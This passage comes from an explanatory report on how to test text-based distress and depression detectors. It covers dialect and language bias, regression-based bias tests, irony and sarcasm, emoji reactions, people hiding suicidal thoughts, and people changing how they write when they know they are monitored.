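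Grammar can also make first-person singular pronouns a weaker marker of depression. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that these pronouns contributed little to its model, probably because depressed users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, often leave out the subject of a sentence. Chinese writers can also use "I" to create closeness with the reader. Korean speakers often drop pronouns too, and *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between "I" words and the severity of depression in Korean patients. But in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students with depressive symptoms did use more first-person singular pronouns when asked to recall a negative memory, so the marker evidently depends on the task as well as the language.

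### Language models on other languages and dialects

A multilingual model may still relate emotions to one another as an English speaker would. Havaldar and colleagues studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words and phrases. The distance between the embeddings of "I feel joy" and "I feel anger" indicates how differently the model represents the two feelings. The researchers measured such distances for 271 emotions and compared the pattern in each language with the English one. The average correlation between the Japanese and English patterns was 0.06 between models trained on one language each, and 0.49 within one multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa. The Spanish and Chinese patterns were also closer to English in the multilingual model. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotions to English ones.

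The single-language models were trained on different collections of text, so they would disagree even if the cultures were identical. Some of the similarity between languages in the multilingual model may also be correct, since joy and anger presumably differ in similar ways for most people. The study shows that embeddings can lose distinctions between languages, but it didn't measure how many emotions a detector would get wrong as a result.

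Havaldar and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations that tend to provoke different reactions in different cultures, such as guests keeping their shoes on indoors. Two fluent speakers of each language rated the answers. For Chinese and Japanese, the answers seemed less appropriate when the question was in that language than when it was in English and named the country. In one example, GPT-4 was asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at home and answered that it would be fun and exciting. This may be a translation problem, because the Japanese verb in the question can also mean facing off in a contest, so GPT-4 may have interpreted the question as being about a game.

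*CULEMO* (2025) comes closer to testing a detector, because it asked models to predict which emotion a person living in a given country would feel. Ministral-8B, a fairly small model, reached 72% accuracy for Germany, and GPT-4 reached 65% for Mexico. In some examples, GPT-4 predicted the same emotion whichever country the prompt named. The models performed worst in languages with little text available for training.

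Emotion detection can also work differently for writers of the same language. Dorn and colleagues studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, "I be out every Friday" describes something the speaker does regularly. They used 875 tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014, about half of which had many features of AAVE. Only African American speakers of the dialect labelled the emotions in that half.

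SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets with few features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, at about 12% on average, but 2.8 times as often on AAVE as on other tweets. It also missed joy four times as often on AAVE. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on more diverse writing, narrowed these gaps only slightly. The models seem to have relied too much on swearing, which was more strongly related to their labels than to those of the African American annotators. If a distress score adds negative emotions and subtracts positive ones, detecting anger and missing joy in a cheerful tweet that contains a swear word would both raise the score.

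Only three annotators spoke AAVE, and one or two of them labelled each AAVE tweet. They labelled the emotion they perceived, and nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they had felt. But these annotators generally found more emotion in the tweets than other annotators did, so the excess of false anger detections is unlikely to come from reluctance to label tweets as angry.

GPT-4o-mini is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may have improved. However, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested how ten language models from several parts of the world describe speakers of different dialects. All ten linked AAVE with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a potential roommate, and nine did when the speaker was a neighbour. The study measured opinions of speakers, so it isn't evidence that the models misread distress, but it suggests that switching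 to a model from another country won't remove a bias against a dialect.

### Testing for bias with a regression

Groups may differ in distress, so a difference in their average scores doesn't show that a detector is biased. Dorn and colleagues found that SpanEmo detected more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). Given the errors on the labelled tweets, some of this anger was surely falsely detected, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how residents felt.

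The test therefore has to compare people at the same level of distress. Researchers collect scores and self-reported distress from both groups and fit this equation:

S = β₀ + β₁D + β₂G + β₃(D × G) + e

S is the score, D is self-reported distress, and G is 0 for the comparison group and 1 for the other group. β₁ is the slope in the comparison group, β₂ is the shift error, and β₃ is the slope error. If the comparison group has a slope of 0.5 and β₃ is −0.3, the other group has a slope of 0.2. Rai and colleagues used the same approach on individual markers, such as the use of "I", and then examined the slope within each group.

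If the slopes differ, β₂ is the gap between the groups' scores only where D is zero. In the example with slopes of 0.5 and 0.2, two groups with equal scores at average distress would differ by 0.6 at two standard deviations above average. It helps to set zero at average distress and also report the gap at high distress, where an alarm matters most.

Noise in the self-reports can make a detector seem to score two groups differently at the same level of distress when it doesn't. Suppose the detector treats both groups identically, with its score rising by 0.5 for each standard deviation of distress, and one group is on average one standard deviation more distressed. If the self-reports have a reliability of 0.8 within each group, the estimated slope falls to 0.4. The regression then attributes only 0.4 of the 0.5 difference in average scores to distress, and the other 0.1 looks like bias. Researchers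 can correct for this if they know the reliability.

Bias in the self-reports is harder to correct. *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale* warns that standard questionnaires may under- or overcount some symptoms in East Asian countries, since researchers validated them mainly in the West. *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion* cites surveys in which 3.4% of people in China had ever experienced major depression, compared with 20.6% in the United States. These figures don't separate real differences in depression from differences in reporting. As with alexithymia, the regression can show no bias if a group plays down its distress in both questionnaires and messages, so interviews and reports from relatives would help here too.

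A study may also fail to find bias because it was too small. With a slope of 0.5, about 47 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, but the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations requires nearly 300 per group. A test with 30 bilingual volunteers would miss most of the errors that should worry a developer.

### What a shift does to an alarm

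Suppose again that distress and scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, the slope is 0.5, and an alarm sounds at a score of 1. At every level of distress, one group writes half a standard deviation more negatively than the comparison group, and another writes half a standard deviation more neutrally.

| Distress (standard deviations above average) | Group that writes more neutrally | Comparison group | Group that writes more negatively |
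|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12% | 28% |
| 1 | 12% | 28% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 50% | 72% |
| 3 | 50% | 72% | 88% |

In the group that writes more negatively, the false alarm rate among people with average distress rises from 12% to 28%. In the group that writes more neutrally, the alarm detects only 28% of highly distressed people (two standard deviations above average) instead of 50%.

Each column is the same as the one beside it, moved by one row, because a shift of 0.5 divided by a slope of 0.5 equals one standard deviation of distress. The detector therefore scores people who write more negatively as if they were one standard deviation more distressed than they are. The same shift matters more when the slope is lower, and at a slope of 0.25 it would equal two standard deviations.

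### Correcting scores by group

The obvious remedy is to subtract the shift, or equivalently to give each group its own threshold. With an alarm at 1.5 for the group that writes more negatively and 0.5 for the group that writes more neutrally, every column in the table would match the middle one. A single threshold treats equally distressed people very differently here, though it may look neutral. If a developer knows about the shift and leaves it in place, the group that writes more neutrally will get less help.

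The correction has to come from the regression. Adjusting the thresholds until the alarm sounds equally often in every group goes wrong if one group really is more distressed. Suppose there is no shift and a group is one standard deviation more distressed on average. Its average score would be 0.5 higher, and subtracting that difference would introduce an error, reducing the chance of catching a highly distressed member from 50% to 28%.

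Separate thresholds for each group also can't make up for a score that barely tracks distress, so a company would need better text or a better detector. If scores behaved as in the example, with Rai and colleagues' correlations of 0.39 for White users and 0.13 for Black users as the slopes, the company could set thresholds that caught half of the people two standard deviations above average depression in each group. Those thresholds would also flag about 20% of White users and 40% of Black users with average depression.

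One objection is that group calibration stereotypes people. If the shift averages 0.5 but varies between members with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of the group have no shift or one in the opposite direction. Raising their threshold makes the alarm less likely to sound when they are in severe distress. De Freitas stresses how much Black Americans differ from one another in education, income, family structure and cultural identity, which makes such variation likely. The average correction still helps more members than it harms, but that doesn't help someone whose distress the alarm misses as a result.

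Many people also belong to more than one group. A woman who grew up in Changsha and lives in Toronto may write to her mother in one style and to her colleagues in another. Dorn and colleagues measured dialect density, the concentration of AAVE features in each text, instead of sorting people by race, because not all African Americans use AAVE and some other people do. A detector could similarly adjust for the language and dialect of each message. Automatic measures of dialect make mistakes, but the adjustment would reflect how the person is writing at that moment.

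Group calibration also needs personal data from users, who may not want to tell a mental health app their race or first language. Guessing it from their writing without asking would be worse. Bias testing needs such data only from volunteers. Methods that reduce bias during training, such as those that *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) compares, also need it only from volunteers, because the finished detector doesn't have to know who is writing.

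For a service that follows people over time, it is often better to compare each message with the writer's own usual score. This removes any constant shift in the scores, whatever its source, without assigning anyone to a group. It doesn't correct slope errors, where scores change too much or too little as distress changes, and it would hide the distress of someone who was already miserable when she signed up. Asking new users to rate their mood a few times would help identify her if she is willing to report it.

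## Testing irony, jokes and exaggeration

Comparing a message with the writer's usual score works only if her words roughly reflect how she feels. In irony, people write something at odds with what they mean, and their words often suggest the opposite feeling. In one tweet from Oprea and Magdy's *iSarcasm* (2019), a collection of sarcastic tweets with explanations from their writers, the writer thanks an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The writer was angry because the author had berated them in front of the audience.

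Irony can make a distress score too low, as it would here, and jokes and exaggeration can make it too high. Some invented examples:

| Message | Literal reading | Probable meaning | Error if taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, just great," after a missed train | Pleasure | Annoyance | Distress too low |
| "Not the best week," after losing a job | Mild disappointment | Serious upset | Distress too low |
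| "This meeting will be the death of me" | Danger | Boredom | Distress too high |
| "Worst day of my life," about a parking ticket | Severe distress | Irritation | Distress too high |
| "I'm dead," with a laughing emoji | Death | Amusement | Distress too high |

A current language model probably gets most of these right because they are stock phrases. Phrases that some people mean literally and others don't are harder.

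The errors don't necessarily cancel out over many messages. Suppose a woman sends ten messages in a calm week, six cheerful and four complaining. In a bad week she sends two cheerful messages and eight complaints, but words four of the complaints as praise. A literal detector counts six cheerful messages and four complaints in both weeks, so its score doesn't change.

A writer who habitually exaggerates has few stronger words left for a real disaster. Suppose her messages score 80 when her distress is 2 out of 10 and 90 when it is 9. That is a rise of 10 points, whereas the detector in the first section, with a slope of 5 points per point of distress, would show a rise of 35. Subtracting her usual score corrects for the exaggeration, but the 10-point rise is no bigger than the typical noise in one message.

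### Sarcasm as its author meant it

Most collections of sarcastic text rely on readers' judgments or on hashtags such as #sarcasm. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016), a survey, also lists collections built from Amazon reviews and from the sitcom *Friends*, whose scriptwriters presumably wanted all viewers to recognize the sarcasm. For iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users had to explain why the first tweet was sarcastic and reword it plainly. After a linguist removed tweets with unclear explanations, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 other tweets remained. None of them contained the usual sarcasm hashtags.

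Three readers then labelled each of 459 tweets, and the majority label counted. The people who wrote the tweets had meant 87 of them as sarcastic, and the readers recognised 61 of those. The readers also labelled 50 of the other 372 as sarcastic, so 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. Their F1 score was 0.616.

These figures give a kappa of about 0.51 between the readers' majority vote and the writers, while any two readers agreed with each other at only 0.36 to 0.39. Labat and colleagues found the reverse for emotions: readers agreed much more with one another than with the writer. Voting explains part of the difference, because it cancels out individual readers' mistakes. Readers' mistakes about sarcasm may also be more scattered, in which case a larger panel would help. The writers' labels have weaknesses too. People probably chose tweets whose sarcasm was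 easy to explain, and some may have forgotten the tone of the tweets they called sincere.

Oprea and Magdy also tested seven sarcasm detectors, including the best performers on earlier datasets, where they had F1 scores of up to 0.874. On iSarcasm the best detector scored 0.364, only slightly better than the 0.32 it would get by marking every tweet as sarcastic.

All seven date from 2018 or earlier, and current language models would almost certainly do better. A high score on reader-labelled tweets doesn't show how much better, because a model that matched the readers' majority verdict perfectly would still get only 0.616 against the authors' own labels. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested generally did better than human readers, which offers a hint. But that test was about emotions in general, and Li and colleagues suggest that sarcasm may be easier because it can come with explicit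 cues such as exaggeration. A company that uses a 2026 model should check it against authors' own labels, preferably on new messages, since the model may have seen old tweets in training.

### When correcting for irony backfires

Detecting irony and then reversing the sentiment score helps only if more than half of the flagged messages are ironic, because reversal corrects the score of each ironic message and spoils the score of each one that isn't. Reversing the score of every tweet that the iSarcasm readers called sarcastic would correct 61 scores and spoil 50. Using the best detector's labels would correct about 69 and spoil about 223. The spoiled scores could include that of a sincere complaint that the detector mistook for a joke.

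It is better to allow for doubt. Let v be the valence of the literal words, from −5 to 5, and p the probability that the writer means the opposite. The best estimate of the intended valence is then

(1 − p)v + p(−v) = (1 − 2p)v

If a message's literal sentiment score v is 4 and the probability p that it is ironic is 0.1, the estimate is 3.2. If p is 0.55, the estimate is −0.4, which looks like a neutral message's score. But the writer is probably either pleased or annoyed, so a detector should report this uncertainty separately from the score. A chatbot could ask the writer what she meant.

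The formula covers only reversals. An exaggerated text should get a smaller score in the same direction, and an understated text should get a larger one. Of the 777 sarcastic tweets, the linguist classed 64 as overstatement and 12 as understatement.

### The tone only the writer hears

Writers could prevent many of these mistakes by marking their tone, but they tend not to see the need. In the five experiments of *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Kruger and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by email. The last two suggest that the cause is egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. For example, a woman who types "great, just great" with a flat voice in mind may forget that her friend can't hear it.

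Writers are therefore poor judges of how clearly their messages show their feelings. Developers who write their own test sentences can make the same mistake, because they know which ones are jokes and may think the wording makes this obvious. Messages that other people wrote for their own purposes make a better test.

In the two decades since those experiments, people have developed ways to signal tone, including emoji and the "/s" that Reddit users add to sarcastic comments. Readers seem to rely heavily on these markers. Oprea and Magdy examined an earlier collection of tweets that readers had labelled after researchers removed the hashtags. Those readers judged 58% of the tweets that had carried a sarcasm hashtag to be sincere. That figure overstates how often people miss sarcasm, because some writers add the hashtag when the words alone wouldn't make the sarcasm clear, and a few use it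 to talk about sarcasm itself.

### How much context helps

Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, describe a puzzle raised by the linguists Sperber and Wilson. A listener who hears "what a great movie" has to recognise the sarcasm to learn that the speaker disliked the film, but can recognise the sarcasm only by already knowing that. If that is right, the listener needs information from outside the sentence. A friend often has this information, but a detector that scores one message at a time does not.

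In the same study, Oprea and Magdy had different groups of readers label 240 tweets by authors aged 25 to 34. When readers saw only the text, their age and whether English was their first language affected how well they recognised the author's intention. When they could also see the author's profile and surrounding tweets, their first language mattered less, but age still had a significant effect, which suggests that extra context doesn't fully replace what people of the same generation share.

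Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, measured how much a person's earlier tweets help a model detect sarcasm. They used one collection labelled by the tweeters' own hashtags, which they removed before training, and another labelled by readers. The table gives the best F1 score for each kind of model. The last row is calculated from the share of sarcastic tweets in each collection.

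| What the model used | Labelled by authors' hashtags | Labelled by readers |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet | 0.863 | 0.711 |
| The author's earlier tweets only | 0.922 | 0.546 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.739 |
| Nothing (every tweet marked sarcastic) | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that a model that was not given the tweet did better on the hashtag collection than one that was. It must have learned which people tend to be sarcastic, or at least to use the hashtag. This is between-person agreement, which is of little use to a service that needs to know which of one user's messages are ironic. The rise from 0.863 to 0.934 may also be largely between-person agreement.

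On the reader-labelled tweets, including earlier tweets raised the score by only 0.028. The test set had 62 tweets, about 17 of them sarcastic, so one or two tweets could account for the difference.

Oprea and Magdy conclude that an author's history predicts whether the author intends sarcasm but not whether readers perceive it. Their evidence is that the history-only model's score rose from 0.546 to 0.827 when they relabelled the second collection by hashtag. But relabelling also raised the share of sarcastic tweets from 27% to 58%, which lifts the score for marking every tweet as sarcastic from 0.43 to 0.73. The model beat that rule by about 0.1 before and after relabelling. The larger hashtag collection, where the model beat it by 0.2, is better evidence that history helps.

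Other kinds of context have helped too. *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (2022), a review, describes a detector that became significantly more accurate when given information about the author, the intended audience and the conversation between them. Another detector in the review estimated the author's mood from recent tweets. That method could fail in a distress detector, because if someone had been cheerful until bad news arrived an hour ago, the earlier tweets would lead it to classify a sarcastic "great" as sincere. The most useful context is often the event itself, and a detector that processes the whole conversation has that context when a user has just told a chatbot that her flight was cancelled.

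### Emoji as evidence of feeling

An emoji in a message can show how the writer means it. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026) summarises experiments in which people often marked sarcasm with a winking or tongue-out emoji, and the wink helped both older and younger readers understand it. However, the paper also cites a study in which Cameroonians and Tanzanians could recognise emotions in real faces but not in emoji. Most statistics on emoji use come from public posts, and people may use emoji differently in private.

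Emoji reactions come from readers, who tap a heart or a thumbs-up under someone else's post. Researchers have used them as emotion labels to train detectors. In *Emoji Reactions on Telegram*, Tardelli, Alvisi and colleagues (2026) checked whether reactions match the tone of the message, using 647,879 messages from 993 cryptocurrency channels. They measured the sentiment of each message with a trained classifier and that of the reactions with a list of emoji scores.

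More than 84% of the negative and neutral messages drew mainly positive reactions, and fewer than 0.3% of the negative messages drew mainly negative ones. The emoji that a language model classified as "joy" also expressed agreement, gratitude and encouragement. A heart under a sad post can mean "I'm here for you", so a detector trained on reactions as labels might score sad posts as happy.

The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. Tardelli and colleagues didn't validate the classifiers on these messages, people in cryptocurrency channels have their own habits, and some administrators offer a mostly positive set of reactions. Still, *DarkGram* (2024), a study of cybercrime channels on Telegram, found a similar pattern. Nine of the ten most common reactions to posts that shared phishing links or malware were approving. The subscribers presumably liked getting the malware,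 but their reactions don't show how the person who posted it felt.

### Getting the joke and missing the feeling

On the evening of the funeral, the bereaved student might text her sister, "Great turnout. Dad would have hated it." She is grieving, even if she smiles as she types the joke. A detector could correctly identify the joke and still not show how distressed she is.

Irony offers some evidence of feeling. Oprea and Magdy describe a theory by the linguist Utsumi in which a speaker is ironic when something has fallen short of expectations and the speaker minds. But they also cite work showing that friends use sarcasm to express affection. The feeling may also be someone else's. One tweet in the iSarcasm dataset joked about a man who had taken 5,000 from a bet that would have paid 295,000. The tweet's writer explained that it played down "the devastation of losing out", but it was the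 man who had lost out, not the writer.

The difference between joking and not being distressed matters most when a system ignores warning signs that it classifies as jokes. Suppose 100 people mention wanting to die, and 90 of them are joking. Suppose 9 of the 90 jokers are in severe distress, perhaps because some people joke to hide it, as are 8 of the 10 who are serious. A perfect joke filter would discard all 90 jokes and miss 9 of the 17 people in severe distress. Keeping the jokes would produce more false alarms, but someone could then ask those people a plain question. The real proportions could be very different, and they can't be estimated from sarcasm labels, which don't record how the writer felt.

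A test can separate the two kinds of error by asking writers for a plain rewording of each message, as Oprea and Magdy did, and for a rating of their distress when they wrote it. The detector then scores both versions. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, it gives "great, just great" a 1 and the plain version a 4, while the writer rates her distress as 7. Irony lowered the score by three points, which a better model with more context might recover. The plain version's score is still three points below her rating. Writers should also reword some sincere messages, because rewording can change a score by itself. If it typically adds a point, irony accounts for only two of the three points between the versions.

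## Testing distress that is hidden or put on for an audience

People who hide their distress want to mislead the reader, so a detector will miss the distress even if it interprets their words correctly. Sarcasm is different, because someone who types "great, just great" after missing a train usually wants to be understood. Other people overstate their distress because they fear nobody will help them otherwise. Whether people hide or overstate distress, their words depend on who will see them and what they expect that person to do.

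Whole groups share some expectations about showing emotion, but one person can write very differently to two readers on the same day.

### One person and two audiences

MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report from August, describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst. In the autumn of 2024 she was between jobs and staying with her parents. She told them about poor sleep and anxiety, which they put down to her job search, and by Thanksgiving she was calling it depression. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in February 2025. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, Sophie had not told her parents or her best friend how bad things were, and her therapist had no idea that she was suicidal.

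Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on her laptop. Rottenberg had mostly used the chatbot for things like recipes and cover letters, but she had also instructed it to act as a therapist and told it that she was having suicidal thoughts. It advised her to see a professional and gave her a crisis line number.

A detector given only what she told her family would have identified her as a worried job-seeker who slept badly. Even a simple detector could have found the problem in her chatbot log, because she stated it outright there. The difference between the two scores would have come almost entirely from which conversations the detector was given.

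A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one became known because she died and the log survived. Reiley believes her daughter would have opened up to people if she hadn't had the chatbot. That may be true, but people hid suicidal thoughts from therapists long before chatbots existed, so this case can't show whether it is.

### How often people hide suicidal thoughts

*Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with about a million participants, found that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone. The studies differed so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 12% to 82%. Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, an article by one of the researchers, gives 38% for thoughts in the past month. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American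 adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found a higher rate. Of 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts, 75.6% said they had told someone.

Part of the gap probably exists because people asked about their whole lives have had more chances to tell someone. The choice of sample also affects the rate. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, also report a high rate of disclosure, 75%, but their sample was 100 adolescents in hospital, some of whom were presumably there because they had told someone.

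People may also tell a sister about their distress but not a doctor. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) reported two online surveys of 4,510 American adults in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*. They found that 37% to 38% of those who had been suicidal had at some point kept it from a clinician. The surveys didn't measure partial concealment, such as admitting to passing suicidal thoughts but hiding a plan.

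In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (2019), McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Of those who died by suicide, 41% had expressed such thoughts when assessed. In non-psychiatric settings, such as primary care, the figure was 22%.

The evidence doesn't show that the other 59% were hiding something. Most of the studies assessed people at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years, and McHugh and colleagues think many of those people probably first had suicidal thoughts closer to their deaths. The gap was shorter in research cited in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026), where half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts within the previous month. Even a month is long enough for such thoughts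 to come and go, so some of those denials were probably true at the time.

### Why they hide them

In Levy and colleagues' surveys, people who had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault could tick several reasons. Embarrassment was the most common, at 71% to 73%. Between half and two thirds didn't want to be judged or lectured, and similar shares didn't want a difficult follow-up, such as medication, or an entry in their medical record.

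Fear of what the listener will do seems to be an especially important reason for hiding suicidal thoughts. *When the clinician becomes the manager* describes a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. A student from another state, quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, held back from a university counsellor because they didn't know the local reporting laws.

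Roske and colleagues analysed 98 popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors. Of the 90 that gave a reason for lying, 31 presented honesty as something that is punished, usually by hospitalisation. Another 28 were about managing other people's feelings and impressions, including five creators who feared upsetting their therapist and seven who were pretending to be well. The researchers found the videos by searching for phrases such as "lying to my therapist", so the figures don't measure how common lying is. The findings still help explain the bereaved student's "Don't worry about me", which is an attempt to manage her friend's feelings.

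Some people keep quiet without meaning to hide anything. *Characterizing Silence*, a study of adolescents who hadn't told family or friends about suicidal thoughts, sorted their reasons into fear of a bad reaction, resistance to intervention, self-reliance, and dismissing the thoughts as unimportant. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 25.9% of participants gave worries about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional, while 15.6% thought the suicidal thoughts would pass. A promise of confidentiality might change what people with the first reason write, but it would do little for those who expect the thoughts to pass, because their reassuring messages are sincere.

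### Looking well on social media

People often present themselves favourably online. Following the sociologist Erving Goffman, Roske and colleagues describe social media posts as performances for an imagined audience. They note that having time to edit and seeing how others react may strengthen this tendency.

For a detector, the size of the slant from editing matters less than whether it changes. Comparing each post with the writer's usual score removes a constant slant, but not one that grows because people edit most heavily on their worst days. In the Facebook study by Kross and colleagues, human judges could still predict writers' moods from their posts, which suggests that some signs of mood survive editing. But the study can't show whether the slant was constant or grew on bad days.

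The 2023 meta-analysis found that people disclosed suicidal thoughts more often in online writing than in speech. This could partly reflect sampling, since researchers can more easily collect posts from people who have already disclosed. Roske and colleagues also cite evidence that people admit to more when they are anonymous or when a setting feels playful, even if the risk to their privacy is the same. One person might therefore post holiday photos under her own name and describe her despair on an anonymous forum. A detector validated on posts under real names needs to be tested again on anonymous ones, and vice versa.

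### Overstating distress

There is much less evidence about exaggeration. *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* reports interviews about screening in the UK armed forces. Some officers worried that personnel could easily manipulate their answers to mask or exaggerate symptoms, though most did not raise this. The study recorded these opinions but did not measure whether personnel manipulated their answers.

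People may exaggerate their distress because plain messages haven't got them help. Suppose a counselling service offers an appointment to anyone who scores at least 60 on the detector from the first section, which gives 10 plus 5 points for each point of distress. A woman at distress 8 would score 50 if she wrote plainly. If she has learned that plain messages get her nowhere, she may choose words that score 60. Her score is then too high by the equivalent of two points of distress, although she does need help. A student at distress 2 who wants a deadline extended could write the same message. The service can't tell the two apart from the words alone, and if it treated strong language as manipulation, it would turn the woman away again.

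If as many people overstate their distress as hide it, the errors may cancel out in a group's average, but each person's score is still wrong.

### What people tell a machine

*A Mobile Application-Based Relational Agent as a Health Professional for COVID-19 Patients* summarises a study by Lucas and colleagues, who built a human-looking virtual interviewer to ask military personnel about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They tested it with 156 people in two stages. Participants were more willing to disclose symptoms to the virtual interviewer than on the official paper form or an anonymised version of it.

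Anonymity alone can't explain this, because the anonymised form offered it too. But the study can't show that people prefer to confide in a machine, because the difference may have come from having a conversation instead of filling in a form. A human interviewer who was equally friendly and equally unable to report anyone might have done as well. *Embodied Conversational Agents in Clinical Psychology*, a review, found some evidence that socially anxious people disclose personal information more easily to a conversational agent than to a human, but none of the studies behind that finding used patients.

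These agents are quite different from a chatbot that someone uses by choice. Still, together with the Rottenberg case, the results make it plausible that some people are franker with a chatbot than with anyone they know. If so, chatbot conversations may give a detector better evidence of distress than texts to friends.

That advantage depends on what users expect the company to do with their words. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact, which lets users name someone the company may alert. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that an alert is possible, and a small team reviews the case before sending a short notice that includes none of the conversation. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, called the feature a small step in the right direction but told NPR that people can switch to an account with no contact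 set up. If they did, the feature's statistics would look reassuring because they would miss those people's distress.

### Reactivity

Reactivity is a change in people's behaviour because they know someone is observing them. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) tested something close to it in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, a study of 611 UK military personnel in Iraq. They alternately handed out two versions of a mental health questionnaire, one anonymous and one that asked for the person's name, service number and address. They assured both groups that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

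| Share of participants | Anonymous form | Form with name |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Symptoms of common mental disorders | 22.9% | 18.1% |
| Agreed "I would be seen as weak" for seeking help | 46.6% | 34.2% |

If the anonymous answers were accurate, the form with names identified only about a third of the probable PTSD cases. Fear and colleagues think it more likely that people underreported when they had to give their names, because nobody gains from exaggerating on an anonymous form. The difference for common mental disorders was smaller in relative terms and could have been due to chance. They suggest that personnel may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness, which would explain why its relative difference was larger.

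The PTSD result is based on 20 people, 15 in one group and 5 in the other. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 500 people per group, and the study had about 300. Significant results from studies this small tend to overstate the effect, so the real gap is probably narrower. The study also used questionnaires, and people may be less guarded in conversation, where they can forget that anyone is watching.

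People may change how they write once they know their messages are monitored, and this reactivity can make a validation study's results stop applying. Suppose a company tests its detector on old conversations, whose writers didn't know that their words could lead to a phone call, and finds that it tracks distress well. If the company then announces that the detector can trigger a call, people who dread one will write differently, and the published accuracy may not hold for their new messages.

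A company could measure this reactivity by telling half of a group of consenting users that their messages might trigger an alert, and the other half that nobody will act on them. If the score rises less with distress in the first half, the difference is how much reactivity weakens the score as a measure of distress. Users may also change their own ratings of their distress if they expect someone to act on them, so the researchers would have to collect those ratings separately, with a firm promise about who will see them. Fear and colleagues could promise not to refer anyone for care because they had already decided not to, whatever a questionnaire revealed. Researchers who want to be able to help a participant in danger can't make that promise, and they should expect less candid answers.

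### Detecting defences

A detector might find concealed distress by identifying defence mechanisms, the ways people shield themselves from painful feelings. Examples are denial, making excuses, and describing an accident in technical detail without any emotion. These defences are often automatic, so a person may use one without deciding to hide anything.

*Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026) describes a contest in detecting psychological defences in written conversations between a support seeker and a supporter. Systems had to classify each of the seeker's messages using the conversation up to that point. They could place it on a clinical scale of seven levels of defence maturity, or label it as showing no defence or needing more context. The data came from *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and covered 200 conversations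 with 2,336 seeker messages.

The best of 21 teams reached a macro F1 score of 0.420 and put 70% of messages in the right category, but a program that always chose the largest category, the most mature defences, would have been right for 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted without any training examples, had a macro F1 of only 0.26. The four best systems all chose the most mature category too often, which is worrying because it makes people seem to be coping better than the annotators judged.

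The labels also have limits. Two trained annotators assigned them with a kappa of 0.64, after practice rounds in which agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.67. In the main round, both could see suggestions from the same language model pipeline, which may have steered them towards the same answers and raised their agreement. The seekers took no part in the labelling, so the labels record what readers inferred about their defences. The organisers acknowledge that short messages can be ambiguous without more knowledge of the person, and say the resulting models are not diagnostic tools.

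The bereaved student's "I'm fine, just tired" is hard to label because the same words could have different causes. If she is deliberately setting her grief aside for the evening, that is suppression, which is at the most mature level of the scale. If she can't admit the grief to herself, it is denial, four levels lower. If she really is just tired, there may be no defence at all. Even the right label wouldn't give her level of distress, because someone who copes in a mature way can be in great pain. A more realistic use of the labels would be to prompt a question when a message looks guarded.

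### Why more text doesn't help

Averaging many messages reduces random noise but doesn't correct for concealment, which biases the score toward less distress. This bias can grow as distress grows, because people in severe distress have more reason to fear that revealing it will put them in hospital, frighten their parents or leave a note in their medical file.

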